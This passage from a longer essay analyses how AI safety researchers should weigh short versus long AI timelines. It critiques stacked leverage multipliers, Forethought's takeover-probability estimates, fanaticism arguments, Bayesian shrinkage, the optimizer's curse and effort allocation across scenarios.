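The mean of a multiplier also depends on which scenario is used as the unit. If a month of work on the long timeline counts as 1, the same month on the short timeline is worth 4,970 on average. If the month on the short timeline counts as 1, the month on the long timeline is worth 20.4 ÷ 243 on average, or about one twelfth, which suggests a multiplier of only 12. A 1-in-10,000 scenario therefore gets either 33% or 0.1% of the weight under the same beliefs. The researcher can avoid this by estimating the expected good in each scenario in a common unit, such as percentage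 points of risk, and only then dividing one by the other.

The errors in the five factors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same person usually guesses all of them, and someone excited about short timelines may overestimate every one. If each true factor is 1.5 rather than 3, the product is 7.6 instead of 243.

### Forethought's estimates

Taylor and MacAskill's note for Forethought contains a real example of stacked multipliers, with every factor written out. They distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI, and equals the improvement in value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

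A greater risk of takeover therefore affects the two kinds of work differently. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% on a short timeline and 80% on a long one. Someone working to prevent takeover has more risk to reduce on the short timeline. But if her work would instead improve a future without takeover, and by the same amount on either timeline, she has only three quarters as much leverage on the short one, because a takeover is more likely to make her work useless.

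For takeover impact, the authors each estimated how valuable the future would be if the full automation of AI research came by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in a "near-best" future, and multiplied four probabilities, each for civilisation avoiding one way of losing that value. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. "Good-enough values" are values that would lead people to a near-best future if they reflected on them well. The last row covers failures to reflect well and failures to combine different people's values.

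| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good-enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
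| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each probability assumes that there has been no takeover and that civilisation has avoided the failures in the rows above. As before, this avoids double counting, and it allows the factors to share causes. One such cause is China gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Taylor puts the chance of this at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining the advantage in 2027. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains the advantage, and at 22% if the United States gains it in 2027. The risk for 2027 is therefore about 0.1 × 50% + 0.85 × 22% ≈ 24%, which leaves the 76% chance of avoiding it shown in the table.

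Taylor's estimate of the future's value on a 2027 timeline is about five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more optimistic about people's values. But leverage depends only on the ratio between the future's value on one timeline and its value on the other, and their ratios are closer. The future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much on a 2035 timeline as on a 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Before considering how likely each date is, someone working against takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if, for each percentage point of risk she could remove on a 2035 timeline, she could remove at least 1.29 points on a 2027 timeline using Taylor's figures, or 1.54 using MacAskill's.

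These break-even figures reduce a multiplier of 3 to about 2.3 or 1.9. If all later dates were like 2035, a researcher who gave the short timeline a 20% probability and 43% of the weight would now give it 37% or 33% of the weight. That is a noticeable drop, but the short timeline would still matter.

The future is also more valuable on a 2035 timeline than on a 2045 one, by 93% on Taylor's published figures and 58% on MacAskill's. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so her 93% should be about 75%.

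The ranking of the dates is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If Taylor had chosen 83%, 62% and 55% instead of 76%, 57% and 50% for 2027, her 2027 and 2035 futures would have been equally valuable. She calls many of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future most valuable on short timelines. They initially expected it to be most valuable on longer timelines, and had not fully appreciated how much China's prospects would matter. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of what one protects.

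### Factors below one

Other factors besides the 1.29 and 1.54 multipliers count against short timelines. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are still junior and would have more influence if AI came later. Some work, such as negotiating an international agreement, also has to happen in sequence. Delaney still finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger, and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

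Counting only the reasons in favour of short timelines can only push the total up. Suppose the researcher starts with multipliers of 3 for neglectedness and 1.5 for easier targeting, which give 4.5. She then divides by 1.3 because the future is less valuable on short timelines, and by 2 because she would be twice as effective with more experience. The result is about 1.7, even though she has accepted two substantial reasons for favouring short timelines.

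Growth can also produce large multipliers in favour of long timelines. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of that would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6, and 18 more years by between 6 and 56. An advocate of long timelines who used 56 as a multiplier would be making the same mistake, because growth also makes the problem less neglected. If the benefit of extra work is inversely proportional to the field's total effort, and a donor's savings grow at the same rate as that effort, the two effects cancel exactly. Her leverage changes only to the extent that the two growth rates differ.

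### The devil's deals

Small improvements can also add up to an absurd result even when every factor is correct. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, God has given a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

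Each trade makes the payoff ten times larger and only 0.1% less likely, so it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Refusing any one of them seems too cautious. But after 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, so the person "predictably" dies shortly afterwards.

An advocate of the leverage argument could try to build a similar series from ever-shorter timelines. If AI arrives in 8 years instead of 16, the field has half as long to work on the problem, so each month of work might do twice as much good. The same reasoning applies to 4 years, 2 years and eventually one day. If leverage rose faster than probability fell, a researcher would plan for AI to arrive tomorrow.

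The series breaks down because work needs time to take effect. Suppose leverage would otherwise be proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of years until AI arrives. A researcher works steadily until then, but each piece of work takes d years to change anything. Whatever she does in the last d years comes too late, so only a share 1 − d/T of her work counts. Her leverage is therefore proportional to

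(1/T) × (1 − d/T)

for T greater than d, and zero otherwise. The illustration below sets leverage at 1 for work that takes effect at once on a 16-year timeline.

| Time until AI arrives | Leverage if work takes effect at once | Leverage if work takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8 years | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 years | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years | 8 | 4 |
| 18 months | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 16 | 0 |
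| 1 day | 5,840 | 0 |

If work takes d years to have an effect, its leverage peaks when AI arrives after 2d years. For work that takes a year, the peak is at two years, where leverage is a little over four times its level at 16 years. For a student programme that takes ten years, the peak is at 20 years. Faster work has a higher peak, which for work that takes one month is 48 times the level at 16 years. But few kinds of safety work take effect that quickly, and the formula assumes that they are as useful as the slower kinds. The numbers on the devil's tickets can grow without limit, but leverage for any given delay can't, because if AI arrives too soon the researcher has no time to do anything.

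### Astronomical stakes

A multiplier compares one AI scenario with another. A different argument says that any work on AI risk is enormously valuable because so many people could live in the future. The two are easy to confuse, since both involve large numbers. Let V be the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and let r be the chance that a project prevents catastrophe in the scenario it is designed for. The researcher is then comparing

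P(short) × r(short) × V(short) with P(long) × r(long) × V(long)

If the future is equally valuable in both scenarios, its value, V, cancels, whether it contains 10 billion lives or 10⁵². If the values differ, only their ratio remains. Taylor and MacAskill estimate this ratio at 1.29 and 1.54 for 2035 compared with 2027. Choosing between two AI safety projects therefore doesn't require believing that the future will be astronomically valuable.

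V doesn't cancel when the alternative is global health. As Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, recounts, Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and considered lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. On these numbers, the reduction is worth

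10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom put the expected value of a tiny reduction in existential risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is far less than his own inputs imply. Either figure would outweigh anything a health charity could do.

In Kosonen's comparison, $10,000 saves about 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If the future held 10⁵² lives, the AI donation would be worth 10⁴² lives. Even with a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would still be worth 100 lives, about 40 times as many as the malaria donation. An argument that relies on stakes of this size fails the escalation test, because almost no reduction in the probability can change its conclusion.

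The case for donating to AI safety doesn't have to rely on such stakes. Kosonen also describes a model in which the risk of extinction, r, is the same every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r in total. If someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, she raises the chance of survival by f × r, so her work is worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

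The risk cancels out because a high risk gives her more to prevent but also means that humanity probably won't last long afterwards. With 11 billion people living 80 years each, v is about 14 billion lives.

Suppose the total risk of extinction is 1 in 6 per century. Lowering it by 1 in 10 billion removes 6 ten-billionths of the risk, which is worth about 8 lives. On these illustrative figures, AI safety still does better than malaria nets, but only by a factor of about 3. Overestimating the donation's chance of success by that factor would reverse the result. A multiplier for short timelines could also determine which option is better, but it would make no difference if 10⁵² lives were at stake.

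Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. As Kosonen explains, the stakes become much larger again if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk falls sharply afterwards. Someone who relies on an astronomical future therefore needs a reason to expect that fall, but someone choosing between short-timeline and long-timeline work doesn't, unless she thinks the fall is more likely on one timeline than on the other.

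### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Someone who accepts fanaticism could reply that a conclusion can be right even if it depends on tiny probabilities and astronomical stakes. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems than accepting it. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanatical choices are absurd, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

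Wilkinson's first argument resembles the devil's deals. Anyone who rejects fanaticism and ranks the deals consistently must refuse one of the trades. He acknowledges that some people will consider this a minor drawback.

He next considers someone who would give up saving one life for certain to get a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some enormous number, but would not give up saving 1,000 lives for that chance, however large the number. Multiplying every outcome in the first choice by 1,000 reverses her preference, although the probabilities and the relative sizes of the outcomes stay the same. She can avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest sure benefit for such a chance. But then, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, she must prefer a trivial benefit at the higher one to an astronomical benefit at the lower one, so her choices would depend on differences in probability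 that nobody could measure.

Wilkinson's strongest argument starts from the fact that the total value of the world includes things nobody can now change, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. He relies on a weak principle called stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. Neither option dominates the other. But if someone is uncertain enough about the value of life in ancient Egypt, adding that unknown value to both options makes the risky one dominate. For one family of distributions with very wide tails, an even chance of being wrong by more than a million lives is enough. A person who rejects fanaticism must therefore let her uncertainty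 about ancient Egypt determine whether she saves a life today.

Wilkinson then replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The person knows that if she spent years resolving her uncertainty, then whatever she discovered, she would prefer to save one life for certain. Until she does the research, she has to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson considers this worse than fanaticism. If she tries to avoid this by letting the value of unaffected events change how she ranks her options, her choices will depend on what happened in the ancient world as well as on her beliefs about it.

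Tarsney draws a more positive conclusion from the same mathematics and proposes stochastic dominance as a general rule for choosing under uncertainty. When people are uncertain about the rest of the world, the rule requires them to take most of the ordinary gambles that expected value theory recommends, but lets them refuse gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities. Wilkinson notes that Tarsney's reasoning would still require people to accept many gambles with chances down to one in a billion, and probably much lower. A researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe might therefore have to take that chance seriously.

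In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues that there are options besides accepting fanaticism and requiring people to reject it. He shows that a general ban on fanatical preferences conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that reason may leave some choices between a sure good and a gamble open, so that a person need not prefer either.

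These arguments make it harder to dismiss a conclusion just because it relies on a small probability, but they don't support any particular multiplier. Someone who fully accepts fanaticism and thinks leverage is three times higher on a short timeline should still use a multiplier of 3, not 243. She may also have trouble justifying work on AI safety over the research into computing with positronium that Wilkinson describes, which offers a smaller chance of a larger payoff.

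### Capping the total

A researcher who isn't sure how far to trust her stacked multipliers can cap their product and check whether her decision stays the same. She multiplies her factors as usual, including those below one, and if the total is above the cap, she uses the cap instead. This is cruder than shrinking the estimate towards a prior, but it takes only a minute.

| Probability of the short scenario | Weight with a cap of 3 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 30 | Multiplier of 243, no cap |
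|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% | 98% |
| 15% | 35% | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% | 96% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

The cap should be the largest total multiplier she could defend as a single number, and she can check it against her other beliefs. Suppose she thinks one more career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe on a long timeline. With a multiplier of 243, the chance on a short timeline is about 1 in 400. If 2,000 people are already in the field and each has contributed at least as much as a newcomer would, together they have lowered the short-timeline risk by more than 480 percentage points. Risk can't fall by more than 100 points, so her multiplier can't be above 50. This ceiling is less useful to someone who thinks one career achieves less. If the long-timeline chance is 1 in 1.6 million,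 the ceiling is 800.

In *Timelines to what?*, the policy job is better than the master's degree whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds about 1.2, so even a cap of 1.5 leaves the decision unchanged. Now consider a researcher who gives the short timeline a 15% probability and would abandon her student programme only if that timeline had 90% of the weight. She needs a multiplier of 51 to justify abandoning it. Her stacked multipliers come to 243, which is more than enough, but with a cap of 10 the short timeline gets only 64% of the weight and she should continue. Before giving up the programme, she should be able to explain why a month of her work would do 51 times as much good if AI came soon, without splitting the answer into factors of three.

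## Correcting impact estimates that rest on weak evidence

A cap on the total is the same however good the evidence is, so it leaves a multiplier of 3 unchanged whether the researcher took it from years of data or made it up. The alternative is to trust each estimate only as much as its evidence justifies.

### Robust and made-up probabilities

The philosopher Richard Chappell, a reader of Lewis's post, wanted to reserve the word "Pascalian" for more or less invented probabilities. His example is voting, which seems worthwhile if the result affects N people and one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding it. A larger electorate lowers the chance and raises the stakes by the same factor, so Chappell sees no size at which voting becomes Pascalian. Well-understood models of elections support the 1/N estimate, however small it gets. He thinks a probability is Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously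 tiny and not robustly grounded in evidence.

Lewis shares the intuition but would account for it by adjusting the estimate. Someone who finds AI risk outlandish might cut their estimate of the risk by several orders of magnitude, but should then take the reduced figure at face value. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* considers a similar approach unsatisfactory, because people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Lewis's approach suits the researcher better, since she has to compare two projects and can't do that with hesitancy alone. But she needs a way to decide how large the cut should be.

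### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a method for correcting estimates that rest on weak evidence in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). If one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would pick the second. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

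The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the particular estimate. In Karnofsky's general version, both the prior and the estimate's error follow a bell curve, and the adjusted value is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Multipliers are easier to handle as logarithms. Suppose the researcher's prior is centred on a multiplier of 1, meaning no advantage for short timelines, with variance τ² on the log scale. If her estimate is M and its error has variance σ², then

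ln(adjusted multiplier) = ln M × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

When the variances are equal, the adjusted multiplier is the square root of M. The multiplier of 243 from five factors of 3 shrinks to about 16, and a single factor of 3 shrinks to about 1.7.

| Standard deviation of the error, compared with the prior's | Share of ln M kept | 243 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 80% | 81 | 2.4 |
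| Equal | 50% | 16 | 1.7 |
| Twice as large | 20% | 3 | 1.2 |

If the short timeline has a probability of 15%, a multiplier of 16 gives it about 73% of the weight, down from 98%.

Assuming equal variances is generous to the estimate of 243. Suppose the researcher's prior gives about a 68% chance that the total multiplier is between 1/3 and 3, and each of her five factors has an independent error with the same variance as the prior. The total error then has five times the prior's variance, so she keeps only a sixth of ln M, and 243 shrinks to 2.5. With n such factors, the result is 3 raised to the power n/(n + 1), which is always below 3. Thirty-four factors of 3 could make up for the odds Pascal gives the mugger before any adjustment, but after it they come to 2.9.

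This depends on having one prior for the total. If she sets a separate prior for each factor, each factor shrinks to 1.7, and their product is 16 again and grows with every factor she adds. A single prior seems more reasonable, since she has some sense of how much projects differ in value but very little sense of how much "easier targeting" alone should contribute.

All these adjusted figures are medians. Expected value theory uses means, which are higher. The mean is about 70 where the median is 16, and about 4 where the median is 2.5. A wide prior centred on "no advantage" is therefore less sceptical than it looks.

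Karnofsky applied the method to the mugging, this time without logarithms. If the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so promising more makes the mugger's offer worth less. Someone who instead just gives the mugger's story a 99.99% chance of being nonsense still values the offer at X/10,000, which the mugger can raise as high as he likes by claiming a larger X.

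The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but said that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior is right for the mugger. A bell curve assigns almost no probability to enormous effects, so a prior with fatter tails would discount them less. The size of the adjustment also depends on the width of the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that a type of charity saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

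Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usually write down such a prior well, and preferred to rely on intuition and on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. He has also said that the adjustment defeats an existential risk charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make an impact, but not existential risk charities in general.

### The optimizer's curse

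The researcher has a second reason to shrink her estimate if she chose it because it was the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option often ranks first partly because someone overestimated it.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. Suppose the researcher compares ten equally good projects, and one standard deviation of error is a factor of 3, as assumed above. The best-looking project will typically seem 3^1.54 ≈ 5.4 times as good as it is, so she could arrive at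 a multiplier of 5 just by considering enough projects.

The problem shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, picking the highest estimate selects the best option 73% of the time.

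*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse makes people too optimistic about their choice without necessarily making the choice wrong. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" charities whose true effects came from the same distribution, but gave the speculative ones errors four times as large. Picking the charity with the highest estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Choosing only among the grounded charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

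The remedy is the same Bayesian adjustment, so a researcher who has already shrunk her multiplier towards a suitable prior shouldn't shrink it again to correct for the optimiser's curse. In titotal's simulation, the adjustment multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, after which the choice is right about 75% of the time. The adjustment depends on how widely true effects and errors vary. Nobody observes either spread directly, and titotal warns that bad guesses could make matters worse.

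The optimizer's curse counts against whichever option is more speculative. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that it counts against AI safety research when the alternative is giving people cash, because the value of the research is much less certain. When both options are AI safety projects, one designed for 2040 may well be more speculative than one designed for an earlier date. Errors that affect both projects equally, such as misjudging how hard safety is in general, cancel out.

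### The leverage penalty

Another response to the mugger is to build scepticism about personal influence into the prior. Yudkowsky credits this reasoning to the economist Robin Hanson in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Few people can each be solely responsible for what happens to N others, so a randomly chosen person has about a 1/N chance of being in that position. A claim to affect N people should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Multiplying this by N lives gives an expected value of about one life, whatever number the mugger names. Five dollars would still be worth paying for one life, so Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

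The penalty can make someone impossible to persuade. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. His victim still refuses, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. In a second version, the victim updates on what he has seen. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected value rises from one life to a billion, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning a bit too clever, and says that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong.

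Ordinary evidence is enough to overcome the penalty when the numbers fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived could determine whether the reachable universe supports 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The penalty assigns a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ to being one of those people. But any particular sequence of 226 coin flips is just as improbable, and someone who watches the flips readily believes the result. Looking around a room on Earth gives similarly strong evidence of being one of the 100 billion. Being one of, say, 10,000 people who contribute substantially to saving the future is only another 10 million times less likely.

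The researcher's employment contract can overcome much of that last factor. If 2,000 of the world's 8 billion people work on AI safety, knowing that she is one of them narrows the field by a factor of 4 million. The contract shows that she holds a rare position, but not that people in that position can change the outcome. Yudkowsky himself thinks applying the penalty to real charities is probably a bad idea. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* favours penalising large effects to refuse the mugger, but accepts that someone who does so may still have to take some long-shot gambles.

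### The most influential time in history

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes a related argument about whole eras. He measures influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that probability to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, that ratio is about 3.

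MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, but finding a pack in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history should suspect her reasoning. Such reasoning may be biased because current events are easier to notice than future ones, and because people who want more action on extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

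Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill assumes a vast future when he calculates the prior. People who think the present is pivotal usually believe that humanity might soon die out, leaving few future people. If N is the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions, the prior should be the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average of N. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is still a lot to expect from informal arguments, the only evidence MacAskill saw.

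Choosing between timelines requires much less evidence. The researcher wants to know whether her work would do more good in the next three years than in the decades after, so it doesn't matter whether someone in the year 1,000,000 will have more influence. If she divides the next 21 years into seven equal periods, the first has a 1 in 7 chance of being the most influential before she looks at any evidence. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of the first period raises that to one half. MacAskill also considers a narrower claim, about the next 1,000 years, and still thinks it unlikely that people today can do the most good. But that comparison matters mainly to people who can pass resources on for centuries.

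The 1/N prior matters more for her chance of changing the outcome at all. News about AI can be evidence for a short timeline, but it is hardly evidence that her work would prevent a catastrophe, because a faster model is about equally likely to appear whether or not anyone listens to her. She needs evidence about herself, such as an AI company adopting a method she developed or officials acting on her advice.

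### Thorstad's objection

Chappell has also argued that unproven high-stakes claims deserve some weight, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. His example was the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is unusually high now and will later fall sharply. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this type of argument the nontrivial probability gambit. He says its users give an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence, then rely on the size of the stakes to make the claim important in expectation.

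Thorstad first objects that anyone can make up a strong claim about the distant future. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he is willing to give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such claims compete with one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. He also argues that relying on several unlikely claims at once makes a conclusion far less likely. If it needs five independent claims, each with a 1% probability, its probability is one in 10 billion.

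Chappell answered that he used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, in response to a paper in which Thorstad had treated "inconclusive" arguments as if they ruled the hypothesis out. He finds the carols far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the arithmetic helps only someone who already has grounds for the 1%.

The researcher could make the same move within the leverage argument by saying that her multiplier is probably 1 but has a 1% chance of being 10,000. Its expected value is then about 101, so a short timeline with a 15% probability gets about 95% of the weight. A colleague could just as easily assign a 1% chance to work being 10,000 times as valuable on a long timeline, so neither can settle the disagreement by naming a larger number.

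Thorstad's objection has little force against the probability of a short timeline. AGI will either first arrive on some date or never arrive, so the probabilities of all the dates and of "never" must add up to 100%. Spreading an 80% chance of AGI this century evenly over the remaining years gives any three-year period about 3%, before anyone looks at the evidence. Forecasters who give higher probabilities can cite measured trends and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. They also have track records, and the recent errors that Todd found were mostly underestimates of progress. Their forecasts may still be badly wrong, since none has yet been tested on transformative AI. But people can check the intermediate predictions within months, and forecasters change their numbers when those predictions fail.

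Leverage multipliers have much less evidence behind them. Counts of staff and budgets can show how quickly the field is growing, but nobody has measured how much the value of one more person's work falls as the field grows. Multipliers such as Levin's rest mostly on judgement, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such ratios correctly. We will also observe only one arrival date, so nobody will be able to compare what the same month of work achieves on a short timeline and a long one.

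This matters more for larger claims. The prior used above gives the total multiplier about a 68% chance of being between 1/3 and 3, and a 16% chance of being at least 3, so the researcher would need only modest evidence to believe a multiplier of at least 3. A multiplier of at least 243 has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, and five guesses by the same person are far too little evidence to make it believable. She could begin to collect better evidence by writing down what she expects each project to change, and by when, then checking whether it did. She could use these records to judge how far to trust her estimates of her own impact, though she couldn't work out the multiplier from them.

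## Deciding how much effort to put on short timelines

Suppose that after all these corrections the researcher settles on a multiplier of 3. She still gives the short timeline a probability of 20%, so it has 43% of the weight in her decision. But the right share of her effort to spend on it could be 43%, 100% or 0%, depending on what her options would achieve and what other people are already doing.

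### Weighting a scenario and assuming it

Someone who acts as if AI will certainly come soon keeps one term of the expected-value sum and drops the others. For example, suppose one project does 3 units of good if AI comes soon and nothing otherwise, while another does 2 units if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes later. Their expected values are

first project: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

second project: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

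If the researcher assumed a short timeline, she would pick the first project, even though the second is worth twice as much. The first is better only if the short timeline is more than 50% likely.

Planning around a single scenario makes sense when your choices make no difference in any other. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends the attitude of someone losing a game of Magic, a card game, who knows he will probably lose but keeps watching for the few draws that could save him. The post concedes that this way of thinking might encourage people to plan around "comfortable improbabilities". The card player loses on every other draw whatever he does, but a researcher's choices also matter if AI comes later, so she gives something up by planning only for short timelines.

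### How returns to effort determine the split

How a field or a large funder should divide its effort depends on how quickly extra work becomes less useful. Let x(t) be the effort devoted to scenario t, and let B be the total available. If returns are constant, the hundredth researcher achieves as much as the first, and the total good is

Σ P(t) × L(t) × x(t)

Moving one researcher to the scenario with the highest P × L always raises this total, so everyone should work on that scenario. With two scenarios, a tiny change in the multiplier can move the whole field from one to the other.

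Logarithmic returns, which *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumed, lead to a different answer. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount of good, and the total is

Σ P(t) × L(t) × ln x(t)

One more unit of effort on scenario t adds P(t)L(t) ÷ x(t). If this is higher for one scenario than for another, moving effort to the first raises the total. The best division therefore makes it equal for all scenarios, which happens when

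x(t) = B × P(t)L(t) ÷ Σ P(s)L(s)

Each scenario's share of the effort then equals its weight. The table shows how the short timeline's share changes with the multiplier when its probability is 20%. It includes an intermediate case in which the good done grows with the square root of effort, so the shares are proportional to the square of P × L.

| Multiplier | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
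|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| 3.9 | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| 4.1 | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| 6 | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 75% |

Raising the multiplier from 3.9 to 4.1 moves the entire budget if returns are constant, but only about one percentage point of it if they are logarithmic. Few people could tell those two multipliers apart, so a plan that depends on the difference is fragile. Diminishing returns are more realistic for a field of thousands of people, and they make errors in the multiplier much less harmful.

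### One person and the whole field

The researcher's own effort is too small to change the returns noticeably, so she faces nearly constant returns even if the field doesn't. Landsburg (1997) argues in *Giving your all* that donors whose gifts are small compared with the cause do the most good by giving everything to one cause. She should likewise choose one scenario and work on it full-time, unless she finds a project that does well in both.

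Whether she should work on short or long timelines depends on what everyone else is doing. In a field of 2,000 equally suited people with logarithmic returns, a 43% share means about 860 people working on short timelines. If only 600 are doing so, she would achieve 1.75 times as much by joining them as by working on long timelines. If 1,200 are doing so, she would achieve twice as much by working on long timelines. Either way, specialising does not mean she is certain when AI will arrive.

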